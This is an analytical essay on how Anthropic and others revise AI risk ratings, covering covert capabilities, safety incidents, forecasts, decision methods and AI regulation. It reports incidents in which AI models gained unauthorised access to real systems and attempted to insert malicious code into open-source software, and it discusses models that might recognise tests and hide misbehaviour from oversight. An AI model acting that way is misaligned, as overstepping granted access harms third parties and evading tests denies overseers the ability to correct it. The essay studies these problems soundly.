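Most of the table depends on a single claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic uses the term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to assess and control it. The company has looked for dangerous misalignment and hasn't found any, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model couldn't have hidden it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence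 for it comes largely from tests, and a model with such abilities might recognise that it is being tested.

A made-up example shows how much the claim matters. Suppose the worst possible harm counts as 100 units.

| Kind of misalignment | If the models lack covert capabilities | If they have them |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1 × 20% = 0.02 | 100% × 0.1 × 60% = 0.06 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.1% × 100 × 40% = 0.04 | 2% × 100 × 90% = 1.80 |
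| Unknown and context-dependent | 2% × 5 × 20% = 0.02 | 5% × 5 × 60% = 0.15 |
| **Total expected harm** | **0.08** | **2.01** |

Expected harm is 25 times as high if the claim is false as if it is true. An analyst who thinks there is a 1% chance that the claim is false should put overall expected harm at about 0.10. If an incident raised that chance to 10%, overall expected harm would rise to about 0.27, even though no number in the table had changed.

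Anthropic chose "low" even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". One way to make sense of this is that expected harm has to include the chance that the argument is wrong, as in the formula from Toby Ord and his colleagues. On that reading, "very low" is the risk if the argument holds, and "low" is the real estimate of overall risk, not an added precaution. Anthropic didn't say how likely it thinks the argument is to fail, so outsiders can't tell whether one step on the scale was the right amount.

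Mowshowitz also found an inconsistency. Anthropic's total includes deliberately engineered misalignment, which the company rates separately as "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could never have been "very low". Anthropic may have been using "low" loosely again.

Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium". Reading the report made him slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected stronger arguments. That update is reasonable, because when a company has every reason to make a good case, a weaker case than expected is evidence against its conclusion.

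### The incidents behind the change

Anthropic's own disclosures were among the cybersecurity disclosures that made it less certain. On 30 July 2026 it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the incidents happened during tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

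*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, describes a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their normal safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real targets. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and the most serious of the 19 was an attempt to get malicious code into open-source software.

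The blogger considers the British test the main reason for the new rating. Anthropic referred only to "recent incident disclosures", so it isn't clear how much each case counted. The company hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the British test when it published the August report. Expressing more uncertainty was sensible at that stage, since the company knew something had gone wrong but not why. The report officially covered events up to 15 July, but Anthropic was right to consider what came out in the following month.

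In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose risk the company rated "very low but not negligible" a month later. Anthropic judged the behaviour in all four cases to be misaligned, but it said the models had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks and found no attempt at concealment. The fourth incident doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal.

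The January incident weakens the argument from silence. In February, Anthropic was reassured by the lack of warning signs in earlier models, but its own records already contained a serious event that went unnoticed for about seven months. Mowshowitz similarly points out that Anthropic argues it would notice if its models often behaved badly, yet it found the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

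The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic then widened it to about 481 million, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of the search. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). All four came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might be worse at finding incidents of a different kind.

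### What outside reviewers could see

For the October 2025 report, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic had been too confident that its tests would reveal misaligned reasoning. This made METR slightly less confident in the conclusion, but METR still agreed with it.

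The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. In one of the remaining minor issues, METR asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what would change the conclusion. The August 2026 report partly addressed this by identifying how much depends on covert capabilities.

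METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the argument relied on. It published the list but couldn't publish the answers, so the public had to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic had seen.

METR agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, but said that its confidence came partly from the weeks in which the public had used the model without serious trouble. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. An assessment made before release should therefore express less confidence than one made a month later, even if both give the same rating. Nobody had yet found the incident from January, which suggests that the apparent lack of serious trouble was partly due to trouble going unnoticed.

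METR had much less information when it reviewed the August rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process. METR expects different terms for future reviews. Still, the raised rating got a shallower outside check than the October 2025 rating. It should have got a deeper one, because a reviewer has more to investigate when a report acknowledges more uncertainty.

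The incidents also caused a dispute about access. Anthropic had assured US congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour in the first three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. Casar also complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without sharing the results. In August the company was preparing transcripts for METR, so at least one outsider was due to see some of the evidence. The transcripts would help METR assess the incidents, but testing the claim about safeguards would also require rerunning the tests with the safeguards on.

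The change from "very low" to "low" therefore has a named trigger and an unexplained size, and outsiders can check it only in part.

### A conclusion that leaned on 16 people

Anthropic also rates the risk that AI will automate research, especially research on AI itself, and accelerate progress beyond what society can manage. In February it rated this risk "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized several parts of the reasoning, including how Anthropic had interpreted a survey of 16 of its staff about their use of the model.

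Sixteen answers are weak evidence. Even if the respondents had been chosen at random and had all agreed that the model couldn't replace a researcher, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed (at the 95% confidence level). A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that staff opinions are an indirect measure of what a model can do. Colleagues also share impressions, and they may judge the model by how they use it today when someone else could get more out of it.

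METR was judging Anthropic's argument. The risk could have been very low even though Anthropic hadn't shown that it was, so the proper response was to first become less confident in the rating and then consider whether to change it.

By August Anthropic had become less confident for a different reason. Axios quotes its explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The models had become too good for them. Anthropic now rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in February's table. In September it wrote that it would "continue" to rate the risk as low, and ai.rud.is also described the August rating as unchanged, but neither mentions the increase since February.

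A newer test is a better one for readers to track. According to Mowshowitz, it measures how many technical problems from Anthropic's past a model can correctly diagnose, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably.

| Model | Problems diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level that Anthropic thinks would indicate a full substitute for its research staff | 85% |

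Anthropic has stated in advance what score it would consider alarming, so readers can see how close each new model comes and will notice if the company moves the threshold. Outsiders can't run the test, because its problems are internal to Anthropic. It is also unclear how much a difference of a few points means, given that Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview.

The standards behind the ratings have also changed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy that requires these reports. In April it clarified that its threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Both changes may be improvements, and publishing them lets readers check whether a later verdict differs because the models changed or because the threshold did.

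### A verdict changed after the fact

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, it retroactively changed that rating to "low".

Anthropic had discovered that one of its main safeguards had been partly switched off. The company pays outside firms whose workers rate its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, all the traffic from these workers ran without the filters that block dangerous biological content from May 2025 to April 2026. The traffic included roughly 133 million exchanges and came from about 50,000 people, whom only the outside firms had vetted. The same fault stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught.

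Anthropic published the February rating during the ninth or tenth month of this gap. The safeguards it listed in support of the rating included manual vetting of users who were exempt from the filters. The argument may have been sound for the system Anthropic thought it was running, but the system that tens of thousands of people were using was not the same.

Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 conversations, excluding those by people testing the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. It argued that real help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. But the average worker had about 2,660 exchanges, which means many workers used the models enough to have had such conversations. The reassurance therefore depends on how few conversations were flagged, and so on how well the search worked.

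Raising the February rating was right even though the company found no harm, because a risk rating describes what could have happened given the safeguards in place. The lack of harm is evidence about how many of these workers wanted to misuse the models, but protection was still missing, so the risk was greater than the company had thought.

Of all Anthropic's revisions, this one has the clearest trigger, with dates, numbers of people and a specific fault. The change is again a single step between undefined labels. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, and a reviewer in February would probably have missed the problem, because Anthropic didn't know about it. A review that examines only a company's reasoning will tend to miss faults of this kind, so someone also has to test whether the safeguards are running.

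The weapons rating, which rose in August, can reasonably fall in the next report if Anthropic confirms that it has fixed the filters. The misalignment rating rose that month because the company had learned that it understood its models less well than it thought, and repairing the test environments wouldn't remove that doubt.

### A forecast that moved both ways

Predicted dates for advanced AI have also shifted. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Kokotajlo has since published revisions, sometimes to later dates and sometimes to earlier ones.

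| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | Artificial general intelligence |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Artificial general intelligence |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Fully automated coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Fully automated coding |

When the scenario came out, his median was already later than the year in its title, so comparing his later forecasts with 2027 overstates the first revision by a year. The milestone also changes partway through the table, from general intelligence to fully automated coding, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Fully automated coding could arrive before general intelligence, so the step from "around 2030" to "late 2029" isn't necessarily a change of mind.

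Kokotajlo moved his dates back in 2025 because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. At the end of that year the group also published a new forecasting model, which assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the period before it could fully automate coding. That part of the delay came from rethinking the problem, not from any event. Both are good reasons to revise, but readers should treat them differently because a new assumption is more likely to be wrong than an observation.

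The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, mainly because of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. New models had done better than the earlier trend predicted, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

By a rough calculation, the faster doubling rate explains about three-quarters of the move from late 2029 to mid-2028. From December 2025 to late 2029 is about 47 months, or 8.5 doublings at the old rate. At the new rate, 8.5 doublings take 34 months, which brings the date forward to about October 2028. The group's model is more complicated, since it allows growth to accelerate, but its inputs are public, so a sceptic can change them and see how the forecast moves, which isn't possible when a rating changes from "very low" to "low".

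Later evidence has so far supported the shorter doubling time in the April revision. By November 2026, METR was reporting a doubling time of about 3.6 months. However, this doesn't show that automated coding will arrive once the time horizon reaches the length the group has assumed.

The forecaster may have moved the date from 2028 to 2030 and back by overreacting to recent news, or by carefully updating as progress slowed and then sped up. Four forecasts from one person are too few to tell which. The dates also don't indicate how dangerous the predicted AI systems would be.

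### Forecasts made by AI models

Surveying human panels takes months, so they revise their forecasts slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute can update its Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of AI models' forecasts, more quickly. Querying models is cheap, so the institute can repeat the questions often and show how the forecasts change.

The first results are easier to interpret beside the human forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

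| Catastrophe by | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 12.3% |

The models' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as the recent expert panel's and very close to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The tournament's results have been public for years, and the models have probably learned from text that discusses them. If so, their agreement with the 2022 experts is little additional evidence, although the models might have reached similar estimates independently.

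The four models' forecasts also aren't independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.8, averaging all four forecasts would be only as informative as averaging about 1.2 independent ones (4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8)).

Changes in the median are even harder to interpret than its level, since the median can change when nothing has happened in the world. Suppose the models' forecasts for 2050 were 3%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a developer then replaced the first model with a new version whose forecast was 8%, the median would rise to 7.25%. The new version might have better judgement, or its developer might have trained it to discuss the dangers of AI in a different tone.

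When the models do respond to news, it is news that human forecasters have already seen. Suppose a serious incident leads the expert panel to raise its estimate, and the dashboard's estimate rises in the same week. An analyst who treated the incident, the panel and the dashboard as three reasons for concern would be counting one event three times. The double counting could get worse if experts began to consult the dashboard before answering surveys and the models then used the results as input.

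Keeping the old models running would help the institute tell whether a forecast rose because of the news or because the model changed. It could give an old version and its replacement the same question and news articles. If both produced a higher probability than the earlier forecast, that would suggest that the news mattered. If only the replacement did, that would point to the change of model. Outsiders could repeat the comparison if they had the exact questions and articles and could still use the old version. The comparison would not show whether the new forecast was more accurate.

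## How should decisions use an assessment held with low confidence?

Governments and companies often have to decide before the next revision of an assessment. Some people say that weak evidence is a reason to wait and learn, because restrictions are expensive and may prove pointless. Others say that some harms can't be undone, and strong evidence may come too late to prevent them.

California's legislature has backed both approaches. In 2024 it passed a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose what they know and do. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

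Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, including whether developers hold a model back when something looks wrong, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. That is a reason to look for useful precautions, but it doesn't settle when to take them.

### When waiting pays

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it could learn something first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. If it is, it will do $1 trillion of damage unless the government takes a precaution that costs $40 billion and always works. A study will show whether the system is dangerous, and if it is, there is a 90% chance the result will come in time to prevent the damage.

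Never acting costs $100 billion on average, and acting now costs $40 billion. If the government waits, it has a 9% chance of learning about the danger in time and paying for the precaution, and a 1% chance of learning too late. With *p* for the probability of danger, *w* for the chance of a timely warning, *C* for the cost of the precaution and *L* for the damage:

**expected cost of waiting = p × [w × C + (1 − w) × L]**

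This comes to $13.6 billion, so the chance to learn first is worth $26.4 billion. The next table changes the assumptions.

| What changes | Act now | Wait for the study | Cheaper on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 billion | $13.6 billion | Waiting |
| The chance of a timely warning is 50% | $40 billion | $52 billion | Acting |
| The precaution costs only $5 billion | $5 billion | $10.5 billion | Acting |
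| The chance of a timely warning is 50%, but half the damage is reversible | $40 billion | $27 billion | Waiting |
| The government can lift the precaution after a year and save $30 billion | $13 billion | $13.6 billion | Acting, just |

In the last row, the government pays $10 billion for the first year and the other $30 billion only if the study finds a danger. The government can take the precaution while the study runs. This works only if the government lifts the precaution when the study finds no danger, but agencies and companies that have adapted to a rule may want to keep it.

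Low confidence in the 10% estimate doesn't by itself favour acting now or waiting. With a 90% chance of a timely warning, acting now is better only if the probability of danger is above about 29%. An analyst whose range is 1% to 20% should therefore wait, wherever in that range the true probability lies. With a 50% chance of a timely warning, the threshold falls to about 7.7%, which is inside the range. It would then be worth spending resources on a quick way to narrow the range before deciding.

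### Whether the warning will come in time

Anthropic's recent experience suggests that warnings can come late. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced what the company told investors about its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation has plausibly caused. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

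Acting on expectations makes sense here because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Even the measurements were close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, the evaluator METR used the private version of the company's report to calculate a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

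Doubling the pace of progress is little different in practice from multiplying it by 1.97. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computing power and the efficiency of algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9²), and multiplying it by 1.97 would mean about 76-fold, so precautions should not be much stronger in the first case than in the second. A better rule would tighten precautions gradually as the pace rises, and the policy suggests that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible.

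### Expected value and precaution

Comparing expected values, as in the example of the $40 billion precaution, means listing each option's possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and choosing the option with the best total. The main objection is that when the stakes are enormous, a probability based on almost no evidence can decide the result. Raising the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 10,000 multiplies the expected deaths by 100, but nobody has evidence good enough to tell those two probabilities apart.

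One can start with the probability at which the decision would change, such as the 7.7% given earlier, and judge only whether the risk is above or below it. This helps a little, because that judgment is easier than estimating the risk exactly.

The precautionary principle relies less on exact probabilities. Its best-known form, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone applying the principle first checks that the possible harm is that severe and that credible evidence supports it, then chooses a measure in proportion to the threat and reviews the measure as evidence arrives.

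Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole AI industry: if an AI system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, its developer should have to make "a strong argument" that it won't.

The main objection to precautions is that they carry risks too. A delay might hold up medical research, which Amodei says is why he joined the field. Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company cited competition as part of its reason for dropping an earlier pledge to pause. The argument may well be right, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep building. It is weaker against a law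 that binds every developer in a country, although foreign competitors would remain.

### Testing policies across many futures

In robust decision making, a method from RAND researchers, analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures instead of the one that does best in the most likely future. They list the candidate policies, the goals, and the factors that nobody can predict. They then use a computer model to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors and find the conditions in which it fails. They adjust the policies to fix the failures and run the model again.

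One common measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. The table shows the regret in the earlier example, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | The system is safe | Dangerous, timely warning | Dangerous, late warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| Wait for the study | 0 | 0 | 960 | 960 |
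| Act now and keep the precaution | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Act now and lift it if the system is safe | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Acting now and lifting the precaution later has the smallest worst-case regret in the table, which uses no probabilities. But this result depends on which futures the analyst includes. A critic could add a future in which the system would have been safe, but early restrictions drive developers to a country with weaker rules, where they build something that does $1 trillion of damage. Both policies of acting now would then have a worst-case regret of more than $1 trillion, and waiting would look more robust.

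This is the main objection to the method, because whoever chooses the futures can determine which option comes out best. The usual reply is to ask how likely the awkward future would have to be before it changed the decision. If there is a 50% chance of a timely warning, acting now and lifting the precaution later is better on average than waiting unless the chance of such a backfire exceeds roughly 4%. If there is a 90% chance of a timely warning, a 0.1% chance of a backfire is enough to favour waiting. Analysts therefore still need some idea of the probabilities, but they know which one to focus on.

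### Naming the assumptions

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners list an existing plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would fail without them) and vulnerable (they could fail while the plan is in use). For each of these, they choose signposts, which are indicators that the assumption is failing. They also prepare shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails.

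The claim that Anthropic's models can't deliberately undermine its oversight is a good candidate because much of the company's August argument depended on it. The entries below are illustrative.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Load-bearing assumption | Models can't hide dangerous behaviour from the company's tests |
| How it could break | A new model becomes much better at recognising tests |
| Signpost | Outsiders find serious misbehaviour that the company's tests missed |
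| Shaping action | Make tests harder to distinguish from real work |
| Hedging action | Prepare to remove the model from safety research at short notice |

The main weakness of this method is that people can't list assumptions they don't know they are making. The fault reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) is an example, since planners would be unlikely to choose a signpost for a safeguard they believed was on.

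Signposts can also appear too late, as Anthropic found with the acceleration in its research. A hedge that takes six months to prepare needs a signpost that appears more than six months before the harm.

### Rules that require revision

Several rules now oblige developers to reassess their models.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Six months passing, for a developer's most capable models, or a serious weakening of the case that the risk is acceptable | The EU's AI Office, which independent scientific experts can alert |
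| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model; three months passing, for internal use | The state's attorney general, and some employees through protected disclosures |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The state's attorney general, with oversight from a new state office |
| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months passing, or a model that is much more capable or risky than those already analysed | Employees, and outside reviewers in some cases |

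The EU code comes closest to requiring the kind of assessment this subject needs. Developers who sign it must write scenarios for each major risk they identify and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk and their safeguards. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which is close to choosing signposts. But estimates can be purely qualitative, so a developer can write "low" without a range. The full reports go to the AI Office, so the public can't check most of them.

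SB 53 requires less. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, review their safety framework every year, and justify any material change to it within 30 days. They must also submit summaries to the state of the risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

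SB 53 does not require developers to state a probability or their confidence in one. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that honestly and reasonably rated a risk "very low", and later learned it was higher, would not have broken this rule. That is fair to the company, but the law therefore does little to discourage overconfidence.

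Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53's reporting rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not know which rules apply.

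A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted version does not require them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two later laws that Newsom signed in September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported the laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it feared a patchwork of standards.

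New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Penalties under the RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anthropic's policy is voluntary but more detailed. Version 3.4, which the company listed as current on 2 December 2026, requires an extra risk analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than the models already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. At least 200 employees must receive each full risk report, and staff can report breaches of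 the policy anonymously.

The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has important redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold because of models it expected to build, while its newest released model had not, so it is unclear whether the next report must have an outside review. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, could settle the question by requesting a review.

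### What assessors stand to gain

A reader can allow for an assessor's incentives by treating the assessment like any other evidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being high-risk, and its developer would rate 80% of high-risk models and 95% of safe ones as "low-risk". A "low-risk" rating then reduces the probability only to about 17%. If the developer admits that the risk is high, the probability rises to 50%, because companies seldom say this without good reason. By the same logic, reassurance from a group that campaigns against AI companies should usually count for more than its warnings.

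Rules can make these incentives worse. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that under the company's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare it. The new policy makes the consequences of such a declaration less burdensome, but Williams and Freund compare it to grading your own homework, because the company still decides whether its models have crossed the line that can make outside review compulsory.

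Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in November, nine days before the largest stock market flotation in history. This is evidence that companies don't always hide bad news. But Anthropic also had a strong legal reason to disclose it, because a company selling shares can be sued if its prospectus leaves out important risks. The threat of investor lawsuits may produce franker statements than a voluntary policy does, though only about risks that matter to investors.

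Developers also try to influence the rules they will have to follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic. He thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good rating, but they need access. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell how much of the assessment they can't check.

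Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. They must also be free to publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. These are good rules, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and any reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. METR's published disagreement over the July threshold shows that a reviewer with access can still dissent. But METR agreed with the company about the overall risk, so this was a mild test of its independence. Even a harsh review wouldn't be binding, because Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

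Campaigners gain attention, and often donations, from alarming claims. The day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led a public statement about the dangers of the company's work. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center's own newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Choosing that date was good publicity, but it doesn't make the statement wrong. However, the organisers decided the wording and whom to ask, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many experts would reject the statement.

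Companies can also make it harder to excuse missed goals by setting public goals with dates. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 its own staff and tools could match or beat outside bounty hunters at getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October. The claim is more credible because Anthropic stated the date and the comparison in advance, but Anthropic also judged whether it had succeeded.

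Fixed review dates prevent a company from waiting for a flattering moment to report, but the company can change the schedule. In 2024 Anthropic completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That explanation was reasonable, since hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities. But AI now improves much faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in six, so a report can be badly out of date before the next one is due. Anthropic's extra analyses of new models should cover some of that gap, but the company decides whether a model is different enough to need an extra analysis.
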